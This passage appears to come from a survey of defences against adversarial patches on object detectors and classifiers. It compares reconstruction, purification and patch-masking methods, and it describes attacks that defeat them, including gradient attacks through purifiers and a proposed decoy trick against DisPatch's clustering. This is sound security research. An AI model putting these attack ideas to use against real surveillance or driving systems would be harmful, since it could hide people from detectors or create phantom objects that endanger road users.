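In *Traversing the Subspace of Adversarial Patches*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2024) tested whether patches still work after an autoencoder reconstructs them. They started with 375 patches designed to hide people from YOLOv7-tiny, a small one-stage detector. They trained two autoencoders on these patches, each with a latent code of only two numbers, and pasted the reconstructions onto people in INRIA images. For comparison, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which builds each patch as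 a weighted sum of a few basic images.

| Patch on each person | mAP at IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|
| None | 96% |
| Plain grey | 84% |
| Original adversarial patch | 57% |
| Rebuilt by an ordinary autoencoder | 73% |
| Rebuilt by a variational autoencoder | 72% |
| Rebuilt by PCA, 64 basic images | 70% |

A grey patch lowers the score by covering part of the person. Compared with the grey patch, the original patches lower it by 27 percentage points more, and those from the ordinary autoencoder by 11 points more. About two fifths of the adversarial effect therefore remains after the autoencoder compresses each patch into two numbers.

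This shows that effective patches share a simple structure that an autoencoder can learn. NutNet may not be able to rebuild them, though, because it was trained on clean images and noise, while Bayer and colleagues trained their autoencoders on patches.

A reconstructed patch can also differ greatly from the original and still work as an attack. The variational autoencoder often produced nearly the same picture for different patches, yet these pictures still hid people from the detector. NutNet could detect such a patch because the reconstruction error would be large. The result is more worrying for a defence that passes the reconstruction to the detector, since the rebuilt patch could still hide people.

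### When the patch looks natural

The test can also fail when the patch looks ordinary. A generative network can produce a patch that resembles a dog or a cartoon but still hides its wearer from the detector. An autoencoder trained on everyday photographs may reproduce such a patch accurately.

Lin and colleagues' results suggest that this happens in part. Of the eight hiding patches they tried on YOLOv2, the natural-looking one left the lowest AP after masking, 70.8% in one version and 64.9% in the other. A plain grey patch of the same relative size left 75.1%, so NutNet probably left some of the pattern visible. Zheng and colleagues also found that NutNet recovers less accuracy against natural-looking patches than against others.

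*Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) describes using a diffusion model to make natural-looking patches that SAC failed to stop. SAC may have failed because it had learned from noisy patches and did not recognise other kinds. NutNet avoids training on particular patches, but its training still contrasts clean photographs with noise, and a natural-looking patch, such as a picture of a dog, resembles the photographs much more than the noise.

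Making a patch look natural also restricts the attacker. Without a defence, the printed natural-looking patch succeeded in only 39.0% of frames, while the smaller ordinary patch succeeded in 83.0%.

### Ordinary content and correct labels

NutNet tests whether an area looks like ordinary image content. A class-conditional test, such as the one Deng and colleagues applied to patches, checks whether the image matches the reported label. A picture of a dog on a stop sign is ordinary content, but it does not support the label "speed limit sign". The table compares what the two tests could detect in principle, before an attacker adapts to them.

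| Attack | Autoencoder error | Class-conditional reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract patch that hides a person | Can find the patch | Has no reported label to test |
| Abstract patch reported as a person | Can find the patch | Can reject the label |
| Natural-looking patch that causes a wrong label | Likely to miss it | Can reject the label |
| Realistic picture reported as a person | Likely to miss it | Likely to accept the label |
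| Norm-bounded perturbation that causes a wrong label | Likely to miss it | Can reject the label |

The last row follows from the thresholds, because a typical norm-bounded perturbation changes each pixel by at most 0.031, far less than the pixel error of 0.2 required before NutNet masks anything. Lin and colleagues designed NutNet only for patches and did not test it against such perturbations.

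SCEME's background autoencoder partly fills the gap in the first row, but it depends on the detector's region proposals, while NutNet examines every block.

The two tests also make different mistakes on clean images. A class-conditional test may raise an alarm over a real car with an unusual shape. An autoencoder test may flag an unfamiliar roadside poster, even if the detector labels everything correctly. Masking the poster does no harm, but masking an unfamiliar road sign could hide it from the detector. Such a mistake is easier to recover from when the defence raises an alarm, and Deng and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car could respond by handing the steering to a licensed driver. NutNet gives the detector the masked image without any warning.

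## Cleaning the whole image before detection

NutNet paints suspicious pixels grey and leaves the rest of the photograph unchanged. Purification instead gives the detector a reconstruction of the whole photograph, in the hope that reconstructing it removes the attack. Most purifiers neither compare the reconstruction with the input nor use the detector's labels, so they omit the test that defines analysis by synthesis. DisPatch, a purifier for object detectors, compares the reconstruction with the input to choose which pixels to replace.

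### MagNet and its defeat

In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) used autoencoders both to reject images and to clean them. They trained the autoencoders on clean images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, expecting the networks to output only images resembling those.

Like the capsule test, MagNet first rejects any image whose reconstruction error exceeds a threshold set on clean images. On CIFAR-10, MagNet also runs the classifier on both the image and its reconstruction, and rejects the image if the two sets of class probabilities differ too much. An image that passes goes through an autoencoder called the "reformer", and the final classification uses only its output. The rejection tests are meant for large perturbations and the reformer for small ones.

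MagNet kept accuracy above 99% on MNIST for nine of ten attacks when the attacker knew the classifier but not the defence. When the attacker also had the reformer's weights, every attacked image evaded the defence. Meng and Chen did not find this surprising, because an autoencoder followed by a classifier is a larger classifier, which a gradient attack can target like any other.

MagNet relies on secrecy. It picks an autoencoder at random from many that were trained with a penalty for resembling one another. When the attacker knew the design but not the weights, accuracy against a strong attack rose from 0% to 80%.

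Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, defeated this version within months. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and searched for an image x′ that would fool all of them, by minimising

‖x′ − x‖² + c Σ_j ℓ(A_j(x′)) + d Σ_j max( E_j(x′) − τ_j, 0 )

The first term keeps the perturbation small. In the second term, ℓ measures how far the classifier's output for the reconstruction A_j(x′) is from the attacker's chosen label. The third term penalises each rejection test's score E_j only when it exceeds that test's threshold τ_j. The weights c and d balance the three terms.

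This has two advantages over the L + λE of the first section. The attacker's loss applies to the reconstruction, which is what the classifier receives. The search also stops lowering an error once that error passes the test, whereas the adaptive attack on NutNet kept lowering errors that were already small enough.

The resulting images fooled the real MagNet in 99% of cases on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10, although Carlini and Wagner did not have its weights. MagNet raised the average L2 perturbation needed from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST (37%) and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10 (50%). Carlini and Wagner expected that tuning their attack would reduce these increases.

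### Reconstruction during training only

*Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (Dong, Wei and Lin, 2022) introduced RobustDet, an object detector that uses reconstruction only during training. The work was motivated by the large loss of accuracy on clean images that adversarial training causes in detectors. Zhang and Wang's method, for example, lowered SSD's mAP on clean PASCAL VOC images from 77.5% to 48.0%. Dong and colleagues found that a training step on attacked images usually raised the loss on clean ones, and vice versa.

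RobustDet processes clean and adversarial images differently. A small network, the discriminator, estimates which kind it has received, and RobustDet mixes several sets of convolution filters according to that estimate.

The reconstruction part is optional. Partway through the network, RobustDet predicts a mean and a spread for each feature, as a variational autoencoder does for its latent code. During training it draws random features z from this distribution, and a decoder G turns them into an image. The training loss includes

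‖G(z) − x‖²

where x is the clean image, even if the detector received the attacked version. Both versions must therefore produce features from which the decoder can rebuild the same clean picture. After training, the detector uses the mean features and reconstructs nothing, so there is no picture to compare with the input.

The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The first attack targets the labels and the second targets the boxes, and both change pixels by up to 8 brightness levels. CWA is designed to harm all classes equally, and DAG can also attack segmentation networks.

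| Dataset and detector | Clean | Labels | Boxes | CWA | DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, SSD | 77.5% | 1.8% | 4.5% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| VOC, Zhang and Wang's training | 48.0% | 29.1% | 31.9% | 18.2% | 28.5% |
| VOC, RobustDet without reconstruction | 75.4% | 41.5% | 45.2% | 42.4% | 52.0% |
| VOC, RobustDet with reconstruction | 74.8% | 45.9% | 49.1% | 48.0% | 56.6% |
| COCO, SSD | 42.0% | 0.4% | 1.8% | 0.1% | 8.1% |
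| COCO, RobustDet without reconstruction | 36.7% | 20.6% | 19.4% | 20.5% | 24.5% |
| COCO, RobustDet with reconstruction | 36.0% | 20.0% | 19.0% | 19.9% | 16.5% |

RobustDet keeps most of SSD's accuracy on clean images and resists attacks far better, but most of the gain comes from the mixed filters. Reconstruction adds four to six percentage points under attack on VOC. On COCO it lowers every score, including by eight points under the DAG attack. Dong and colleagues suggest that the underlying VGG16 network is too small to learn to reconstruct so many kinds of object.

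Keeping the random features but dropping the reconstruction loss reduced mAP on VOC under the label attack to 27.5%, well below the 41.5% of the version with neither. Much of the reconstruction loss's benefit therefore comes from offsetting harm done by the rest of its module.

The attacks follow the gradient of the detection loss through the defended network, so they are stronger tests than attacks computed against plain SSD. None is separately designed to make the discriminator classify an attacked image as clean. When Dong and colleagues retrained RobustDet without the loss that protects the discriminator, mAP under the label attack fell by about four points, so the discriminator is a plausible target.

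### A denoising autoencoder in front of YOLO

Song, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Autoencoder-Based Denoising Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*, tried the simplest form of purification on a detector. They passed 999 COCO photographs of vehicles through a small autoencoder and ran YOLOv5 on the outputs.

The attack used Perlin noise, a pattern that graphics programmers use to imitate natural textures. The noise settings were fixed in advance, so the attack did not use YOLOv5's gradients or any knowledge of the autoencoder. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the defence against an attacker who knows about it.

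| Images given to YOLOv5 | mAP, COCO rules | mAP at IoU 0.5 | mAP at IoU 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 28.9% | 48.6% | 30.0% |
| With Perlin noise | 16.4% | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| With Perlin noise, then reconstructed | 17.0% | 30.8% | 16.0% |

The noise lowered mAP by 12.5 percentage points, and the autoencoder recovered 0.6 points, or about 5% of the loss. (Song and colleagues report a recovery of 3.7%, which is the gain relative to the attacked score.) At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the autoencoder recovered 14% of the loss. At 0.75, it lowered the score further, which they attribute to lost detail that the detector needs to place boxes precisely.

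The autoencoder's design explains part of the poor result. Song and colleagues trained it only on clean images and did not reward it for removing anything, and Lin and colleagues had argued that such a network learns to copy its input. The network also hardly has to compress the image, because the code in its middle contains 1,280,000 numbers, while a colour image of 400 by 400 pixels contains 480,000. Song and colleagues did not test the autoencoder on clean images, so the results do not show how much harm came from remaining noise and how much from lost detail.

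### Adding noise and removing it again

Diffusion models provide much stronger purifiers. DiffPure, an early method for classifiers, first mixes the suspect image x with random noise:

x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

ε is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a lies between 0 and 1. A smaller a means more noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps. At each step, a neural network estimates the direction in which the noisy image would become more probable. The purifier moves the image slightly in that direction, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats until all the noise should be gone. The classifier receives the final image.

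Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1 and a = 0.8. A norm-bounded change of 8 brightness levels is about 0.06 on this scale and shrinks to 0.056 after mixing. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.45, eight times as much, so it largely hides the perturbation. Broad shapes survive because the noise averages out over the many pixels they cover.

A patch can turn a black pixel white, a change of 2, which shrinks only to 1.8 and stands out clearly from the same noise. *DIFFender* (Kang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) tested DiffPure against patches, using four amounts of noise. The patch remained with the two smaller amounts, and the image lost its overall structure with the two larger ones, so none of the four removed the patch and kept the scene.

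### Finding patches by comparing denoised versions

The same experiment suggested another use for the diffusion model. With a medium amount of noise, the model restored most of the image reliably, but it could neither restore the patch nor turn it into something natural. Two denoised versions of one image therefore differed mainly inside the patch. Kang and colleagues confirmed this on 100 ImageNet photographs and built DIFFender on it:

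1. DIFFender adds noise to the image and denoises it twice in a single large step, once guided by a text prompt such as "adversarial" and once by an empty prompt.
2. It subtracts one result from the other, repeats this three times, and averages the differences.
3. It marks the pixels with large differences and slightly enlarges the marked area.
4. It runs the full diffusion process to repaint that area, guided by a prompt such as "clean".

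DIFFender compares two reconstructions with each other, rather than comparing a reconstruction with the input. The differences show where the diffusion model's output is uncertain, so DIFFender is closer to NutNet than to a test of the detector's labels.

Kang and colleagues improved the prompts by replacing their words with 16 learned vectors, which they tuned on eight attacked images with known patch positions. This version of DIFFender therefore depends on a few examples of an attack, although the learned prompts also worked on other attacks.

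The DIFFender paper tested the defence on ImageNet classifiers and face recognition. Its adaptive attacks averaged over the random noise and approximated gradients that were hard to compute. Under these attacks, DIFFender was more accurate than the eight other defences compared, including DiffPure. Approximate gradients can make a purifier look stronger than it is, as later attacks on DiffPure showed.

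Wei, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model*, extended the method to infrared cameras and tested it on one-stage and two-stage object detectors. They added a learned infrared term to the prompt, and two more training losses, because infrared images have little texture and look unlike the diffusion model's training images.

### DisPatch: regenerate, then rectify

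Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025) designed *DISPATCH*, a purifier for adversarial patches in ordinary colour images. They call it the first diffusion-based defence for object detection, though DIFFender's infrared version came a year earlier.

DisPatch uses an inpainting model, a diffusion model that fills in missing parts of an image from their surroundings. It scales the image to 512 by 512 pixels and divides it into a checkerboard of 32 by 32 cells, each 16 pixels wide. In one pass the model repaints the white cells based on the black ones, and in the other it does the reverse. Joining the repainted cells gives a new image, R, in which no pixel comes directly from the input I.

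The new image has lost detail everywhere, so DisPatch keeps as much of the input as it can. It measures the colour difference between I and R at every pixel, smooths the result, and sorts the pixels into two groups by k-means clustering. This method finds two average values such that each pixel belongs to the nearer one. DisPatch treats the group with the larger differences as attacked and outputs

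M ⊙ R + (1 − M) ⊙ I

where the mask M is 1 for the attacked group and 0 elsewhere. The detector therefore sees repainted pixels inside the mask and the original photograph outside it.

With 16 rows of cells, a single cell can cover a person's head or a small object, and the model may paint over it. With 64 rows, the cells give the model too little context, and YOLOv3's mAP under a hiding attack drops from 90.3% to 74.7%.

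Cells inside a patch have other patch cells as neighbours. In the NutNet example, the patch is 52 pixels wide in a 416-pixel-wide image. After scaling, it is 64 pixels wide and covers at least 16 cells. About half of these cells remain visible in each pass, so the model repaints the patch partly from the patch itself. This may be why patch-like patterns often remain in DisPatch's output, although Ma and colleagues report that these patterns usually no longer fool the detector.

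### Results for hidden and false objects

The hiding tests used the INRIA photographs of people, with a patch or pattern on every person. Each table cell gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, first without a defence and then with DisPatch.

| Detector | Clean images | Patch of Thys and colleagues | Natural-looking patch | Clothing texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 91.0 → 93.4% | 49.8 → 90.3% | 70.7 → 84.0% | 74.7 → 87.3% |
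| Faster R-CNN | 96.3 → 96.5% | 51.0 → 93.2% | 71.3 → 90.6% | 59.8 → 81.8% |
| DETR | 94.5 → 95.4% | 65.6 → 93.2% | 87.7 → 92.5% | 87.1 → 90.9% |

DisPatch averaged 89.3% over the attacks, compared with 81.2% for NutNet and 87.2% for PAD, which locates patches using a general segmentation model. But PAD found slightly more of the people than DisPatch when Ma and colleagues included stricter IoU thresholds.

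DisPatch even raises mAP on clean images. Ma and colleagues explain that the inpainting model and the detectors were both trained on COCO, so repainted areas may look more like COCO images than the INRIA photographs do. A user whose detector was trained on other images would need an inpainting model trained on similar ones.

For appearing attacks, Ma and colleagues used the 873 photographs of printed patches that Lin and colleagues had also tried. An attack counted as successful if the detector reported a false object with a confidence above 0.3 that overlapped the patch even slightly. When any false object would do, DisPatch lowered the success rate from 42.4% to 24.8%, which is still more than half the original rate and almost the same as NutNet's 25.0%. When the attacker wanted a particular class, the rate fell from 8.2% to 1.3%. NutNet did much worse on these photographs than in its own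 tests, where it stopped two pasted patches almost completely.

In a further test, a person wore a printed patch about 30 cm square. A hiding attack counted as successful unless the detector found the person with a confidence above 0.9. On YOLOv3, DisPatch cut the attack's success rate from 80–100% to 17–26%, depending on the light. On Faster R-CNN, the rate fell from about 40% to at most 9%. Like NutNet's videos, the 600 frames cover few independent situations.

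DisPatch takes 0.32 seconds per image on a powerful data-centre processor, not counting the detector. That is fast enough for recorded surveillance video but too slow for a moving car. DisPatch uses five denoising steps, and using 50 made it slower without improving the results.

### The adaptive tests of DisPatch

Ma and colleagues modelled an attacker who knows the detector, the inpainting model and the method. As in the test of NutNet, the attacker minimises L + αE, but E is now the average difference between the patch and its repainted version. The table gives the mAP of YOLOv3 on the attacked images without and with DisPatch.

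| Patch | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of Thys and colleagues | 49.8 / 90.3% | 76.1 / 90.8% | 80.2 / 90.8% | 85.7 / 90.4% |
| Natural-looking patch | 70.7 / 84.0% | 76.5 / 84.5% | 80.8 / 86.4% | 82.6 / 86.8% |

With DisPatch in place, no adaptive patch did better than the ordinary one. As α grew, DisPatch masked less of the patch, but the patch also lost its effect on the detector. The two gradients conflicted, as Lin and colleagues had found for NutNet.

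An adaptive attack that does worse than an ordinary one is usually a poor attack, and here the flaw is in the loss. The hiding term is the original one, computed on the image before purification, so the attack looks only for patches that DisPatch leaves unchanged. A patch could also succeed if DisPatch repainted it into something that still hides the person. Carlini and Wagner tested for this kind of success against MagNet by applying the attacker's loss to its reconstruction, but Ma and colleagues describe no such test.

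An attacker could also exploit the clustering. K-means has no fixed threshold, so whether a difference counts as large depends on the rest of the image. Suppose 95% of the pixels differ from their repainted versions by 0.05, and a hiding patch covering 2% differs by 0.3. If the attacker adds a decoy that covers the remaining 3% and differs by 1.0, k-means puts the decoy in one group and everything else in the other. DisPatch would then repaint the decoy and keep the patch. Smoothing and a more varied background would complicate this, and Ma and colleagues did not test decoys.

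### DiffBreak: steering the purifier

The strongest evidence against diffusion purification comes from image classifiers. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2025), in *DiffBreak*, dispute the main reason for trusting it, which is that the purifier can output only natural images. In theory, the probability that a purifier turns the input x into the picture x̂ is proportional to

p(x̂) · exp( −a ‖x̂ − x‖² / (2(1 − a)) )

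where p(x̂) is the probability of x̂ among natural images, and a sets the amount of noise as before. The formula favours pictures that are natural and close to the input, much as ABS favours a typical latent code and a small reconstruction error. An output that is both unnatural and misleading should then be very rare.

The formula holds only if the neural network that guides the denoising is accurate, and that network takes the attacked image as input. An attacker who follows the classifier's gradient back through every denoising step can find pixel changes that alter the network's estimates and steer the purifier towards images that the classifier gets wrong. Kassis and colleagues prove that the attack acts on the whole chain of denoising steps as if the attacker were tuning the network's weights, even though the weights stay the same. The theorem does not establish how much damage this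 does, which has to be measured by experiment.

Kassis and colleagues give two reasons why earlier experiments found purification fairly robust. The first is that the gradients were faulty. Storing every denoising step takes too much memory, so programs recompute the steps when they need them. Existing code made small timing errors when doing this, or averaged over too few noise samples. Correcting the gradients alone lowered DiffPure's accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images from 62.11% to 48.05%, with each image purified once at the end.

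The other reason was that each image was purified only once. The noise is random, so an attacked image may fool the classifier on some runs and not on others. An attack that succeeds in 20% of runs will usually fail in a single run, but it has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten. A defender can purify the image several times and take a majority vote. With ten runs, the same attack would then succeed less than 1% of the time.

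The table shows accuracy under both rules. In the "worst run" column, an image counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly after every purification. GDMP is a variant that also uses the input to guide the denoising. Pixel changes were at most 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, except in the last column.

| Purifier, dataset and classifier | Clean, vote | Attacked, worst run | Attacked, vote | Low-frequency attack, vote |
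|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 91.0% | 17.2% | 39.5% | 3.1% |
| GDMP, CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 92.2% | 7.0% | 16.8% | 0.4% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 77.0% | 12.1% | 29.7% | 0% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet, DeiT-S | 77.3% | 21.1% | 32.8% | 0% |
| GDMP, ImageNet, DeiT-S | 75.0% | 20.7% | 32.8% | 0.4% |

The low-frequency attack uses learned smoothing filters to change groups of neighbouring pixels together, because the purifier's noise hides such broad changes less well. It limits a measure of visible difference instead of the change to each pixel, so its results are not directly comparable with those in the other columns. However, Kassis and colleagues chose a limit below which earlier work had found changes hard to notice.

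The same study also tested MimicDiffusion, which generates a new picture from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. Its published accuracy under attack was about 92%, but the original test had left out the gradients that pass through the guidance. When the study included these gradients and purified each image 128 times, accuracy fell to between 3 and 4% for the worst run and about 26 to 28% for a vote across the runs.

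The tests used 256 images per dataset, which is enough to establish drops of this size. The results are consistent with the earlier finding in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* that much of purifiers' apparent robustness comes from random noise the attacker had not accounted for. In a February 2026 revision, Kassis and colleagues still call purification promising because it preserves accuracy on clean images. They suggest changing the denoising process in ways the attacker cannot observe, an idea similar to MagNet's secret autoencoders.

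### How far this applies to object detectors

The method of attack that Kassis and colleagues used also applies to DisPatch, although their percentages do not, because they tested neither detectors nor patches. A detector's loss has gradients, as a classifier's does, and an attacker can backpropagate them through an inpainting model. This takes far less memory for DisPatch, which uses five denoising steps, than for purifiers that use many more. The k-means mask blocks gradients, but an attacker could hold the mask fixed during each attack step and recompute it afterwards.

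The checkerboard leaves about half of the patch visible in each pass, so such an attack can use the visible cells to influence what the model paints in the others. The attacker controls far fewer pixels than in the DiffBreak tests but may change them much more, and only an experiment can show which difference matters more.

Randomness in purification affects the two main attack goals differently. To hide a person from a camera, an attack has to succeed in most frames, so an occasional failure of purification does little to help the attacker. A phantom pedestrian may make a car brake after appearing in only a few frames, and each frame gives the attacker another attempt. Ma and colleagues report averages over three runs of DisPatch, which do not show how often the worst run fails.

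A majority vote across several runs would help against both, but the defence would have to match the detector's boxes between runs before counting votes. Ten runs of DisPatch would also take more than three seconds per image.

Like NutNet, DisPatch offers little protection against norm-bounded perturbations, because most of the perturbed pixels would stay outside the mask.

### What replacing the input discards

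A purifier that passes on its reconstruction without comparing it with the input loses real detail, as the drop in YOLOv5's score at an IoU threshold of 0.75 shows. It also leaves the reconstruction error unused, though that error could have shown that the cleaning had failed.

Carlini and Wagner measured such a failure in APE-GAN, a purifier that resembles MagNet but uses a generative adversarial network. APE-GAN moved the attacked images further from the originals, raising the average L2 distance from 4.3 to 5.8, and made faint lines in the attacked images more pronounced. By the triangle inequality, it changed the attacked images by at least 1.5 on average. A test of the reconstruction error might have detected a change of that size, although an attacker who knew of the test would try to keep the change small, as in the attack on MagNet.

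DisPatch uses this information to protect the rest of the photograph. In areas without a patch, its average squared change per pixel was 0.0024, compared with 0.0066 for PAD and 0.0011 for NutNet. But k-means always forms two groups, so DisPatch repaints part of every image, attacked or not. It replaces pixels where the difference is large, but never issues a warning.

None of these purifiers checks the detector's label afterwards, so, like NutNet, they would probably leave a realistic picture of a pedestrian in place. An inpainting model could also replace a real, distant pedestrian with plausible road. The detector would then correctly find no one in the cleaned image, and only a comparison with the original photograph could show that someone is missing.

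## Independent comparisons of defences for object detectors

Most results for defences such as NutNet and DisPatch come from the researchers who designed them, who also chose the attacks, the images and the settings of competing methods. Zheng and colleagues compared eleven defences, none of which they had designed, in a benchmark for adversarial patches presented at ICCV 2025. NutNet came first by a small margin. The benchmark includes no adversarially trained detector, so it does not compare NutNet with adversarial training.

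### Eleven defences against 94 patches

Zheng and colleagues used 13 attack methods to make 94 patches for 11 detectors, including Faster R-CNN, five versions of YOLO and a transformer-based detector. The attacker had full access to the detector's weights but ignored the defences. They pasted each patch into 1,000 photographs from INRIA and COCO, producing 94,000 images. For the hiding attacks, they pasted the patch onto every person in the photograph.

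The main measure is the AP for people at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The table gives the average on clean images, the average over all hiding attacks, and the lowest score for any attack on any detector. It leaves out two defences with mathematical guarantees, which Zheng and colleagues tested separately.

| Defence | What it looks for | Clean | Attacked, average | Attacked, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
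| None | – | 92.7% | 30.7% | – |
| NutNet | High autoencoder error | 89.4% | 76.5% | 55.8% |
| PAD | Areas unlike their surroundings | 91.4% | 76.1% | 41.0% |
| NAPGuard | Patches like those in its training set | 92.7% | 75.9% | 46.9% |
| LGS | Abrupt changes between pixels | 86.6% | 71.6% | 29.6% |
| Adversarial YOLO | Patches, as an extra object class | 92.7% | 63.1% | 26.6% |
| SAC | Patches like those in its training set | 92.7% | 60.9% | 20.6% |
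| Jedi | Unpredictable pixel values | 87.9% | 58.9% | 19.0% |
| Zmask | Unusually strong internal responses | 91.0% | 56.7% | 6.4% |
| DIFFender | Differences between denoised versions | 86.6% | 56.2% | 12.0% |

The averages of NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard are within 0.6 percentage points of each other. NAPGuard did best on five detectors, NutNet on four and PAD on two. NutNet's clearest advantage is that its lowest score is almost nine points higher than the lowest score of any other defence. It is also one of the faster methods, while PAD takes about 30 seconds per image.

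Lin and colleagues, who designed NutNet, reported a 0.4% loss of accuracy on clean images, but in the benchmark the loss averaged 3.3 percentage points and reached 8.4 points on YOLOv7. On that detector, NutNet even lowered the average score under attack, from 65.1% to 63.7%. Zheng and colleagues found that NutNet tends to mistake background for a patch.

Zheng and colleagues also measured the IoU between each mask and the true patch. For the patch of Thys and colleagues, the IoU was 65% for NAPGuard's masks and only 21% for NutNet's, yet the AP for people was similar, at 74.4% with NAPGuard and 72.3% with NutNet. A defence can evidently restore detections with an inaccurate mask. Zheng and colleagues therefore advise against judging defences by how accurately they locate patches, which some earlier papers had done.

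For appearing attacks, the benchmark uses a single patch, designed to make YOLOv2 detect a person. NutNet and PAD reduced the AP for the false person to zero on all six detectors tested, while DIFFender raised this AP on SSD from 3.0% to 12.6%. Results from one patch are weak evidence, and NutNet did much worse on the photographs of printed patches used in the DisPatch paper.

### Natural-looking patches

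The next table shows the AP for detecting people under three patch attacks. One uses the patch of Thys and colleagues, and the other two use natural-looking patches, one made with a generative adversarial network and one with a diffusion model.

| Patch | No defence | NutNet | PAD | NAPGuard | DIFFender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues | 33.9% | 72.3% | 68.4% | 74.4% | 51.6% |
| Natural-looking, adversarial network | 73.5% | 80.5% | 83.2% | 81.3% | 67.5% |
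| Natural-looking, diffusion model | 71.2% | 81.3% | 84.6% | 74.0% | 72.1% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude from the small gains in score that most defences perform poorly against natural-looking patches. But these patches lower the score less to begin with, so there is less to recover. NutNet recovers about two thirds of the loss from the clean average of 92.7% under the patch of Thys and colleagues, and between a third and a half under the natural-looking patches. The natural-looking patches therefore evade NutNet better, but people wearing them are still easier to detect than people wearing the patch of Thys and colleagues.

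Zheng and colleagues suggest that defences miss natural-looking patches because these differ from the abstract patches that defences are usually trained on. They measure this difference with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two sets of images by the features that a neural network computes from them. Earlier researchers had suggested that natural-looking patches are harder to catch because they contain a smaller amount of fine, high-contrast detail, but Zheng and colleagues found little difference in such detail.

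This explanation fits SAC and NAPGuard, which learn from examples of patches, better than NutNet, which learns from clean photographs and noise. By the same measure, the natural-looking patches made for Faster R-CNN are further from clean images (156 and 159) than the abstract ones (91 to 127). If NutNet responded to that distance, it should find the natural-looking patches more easily. However, the distance describes whole images and may have little bearing on NutNet's blocks of 13 by 13 pixels.

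Retraining SAC, Adversarial YOLO and NAPGuard on the benchmark's own patches raised their AP by 15.09 percentage points on average, which supports the point about training data. On a rectangular patch from an attack that was not in the training set, SAC improved from 4.2% to 71.3% and NAPGuard from 52.2% to 73.2%. Zheng and colleagues report 64.1% for NutNet on the same attack. NutNet's lead over trained patch finders may therefore depend on how varied the finders' training patches are.

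### Whether the benchmark treats each defence fairly

Zheng and colleagues tested all the defences with the same detectors and patches, but not every defence ran as its designers intended. The published code for DIFFender was incomplete, so they rebuilt the missing parts. DIFFender may have ranked low partly because of this and partly because it was originally designed for classifiers.

LGS normally smooths suspicious areas. Zheng and colleagues replaced the smoothing with the filling that other defences use, because many modern patches are already smooth. This probably helped LGS. Zmask needs reference data, which they took from the INRIA and COCO test sets. This gave Zmask an advantage over the other defences, but it still did badly.

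NutNet was tested with its designers' code, and the INRIA images suit it fairly well. In the physical tests, with 30 printed patches and 540 frames, many other defences overtook PAD because it tended to mistake people for patches.

The choice of attacks matters more than these details. Every test concerns people, and no attack tries to make the detector give a real object the wrong label. Mislabelling is the error that reconstruction from the predicted label should catch best, but no defence in the benchmark uses such reconstruction. The results therefore compare ways of finding patches and are not evidence for or against analysis by synthesis in its full sense.

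### Adaptive attacks in the benchmark

Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks substantially weaken many of the defences. SAC was easy to bypass, PAD stayed fairly robust, and NutNet was more vulnerable than DIFFender. They conclude that a defence holds up better if it uses a complex or random model or looks for a property that a patch needs in order to work.

However, Zheng and colleagues tested each defence against a different adaptive attack. They repeated the attacks from the original papers for NutNet, SAC, DIFFender, Jedi and Zmask, and designed their own for the other defences. They therefore tested NutNet only against the weighted-sum attack of Lin and colleagues, with the same weaknesses.

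Against NAPGuard and Adversarial YOLO, the attacker could add the defence's own output to the loss. Gradients do not pass through PAD, so the attack on it only optimised the patch to resemble its surroundings. PAD's good result may therefore reflect a weaker attack. An attacker could approximate the missing gradients, or use a search that needs only the defence's outputs.

DIFFender's randomness may be a similar obstacle, as DiffPure's was in early tests. The results for Jedi and Zmask are more promising, because Zheng and colleagues found that suppressing the properties these two defences detect also weakens the patch. But both were among the weakest defences against ordinary attacks, so they had less protection to lose.

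### Outlining patches and filling them in

Segment and Complete (SAC, 2022) is an early and widely copied alternative to reconstruction. It trains a segmentation network to outline patches, extends each outline to a full patch shape and removes the area inside. The training includes attacks on the segmentation network itself. In the benchmark, SAC did not damage clean images, but it missed patches unlike its training examples.

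Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025), in *Saliuitl*, extended their earlier patch detector SpaNN so that it also repairs the image. As in SpaNN, a small network first predicts whether the image contains a patch. If so, Saliuitl uses the surrounding image to fill in the areas with the strongest responses, enlarges the filled area step by step, and adds any new objects the detector finds.

They tested it on YOLOv2 with patches covering 20% of an object's box. The first number in each cell of the table is the recovery rate, the share of successfully attacked images for which the defence restored the original detections. The second is the share of the corresponding clean images for which the defence spoiled the detections.

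| Test | Saliuitl | NutNet | PAD | ObjectSeeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA, one object attacked | 59% / 2% | 32% / 15% | 32% / 30% | 65% / 0% |
| INRIA, all objects attacked | 47% / 0% | 13% / 7% | 22% / 25% | 42% / 0% |
| VOC, one object attacked | 54% / 3% | 16% / 15% | 29% / 26% | 65% / 1% |
| VOC, all objects attacked | 40% / 1% | 1% / 6% | 15% / 16% | 43% / 0% |

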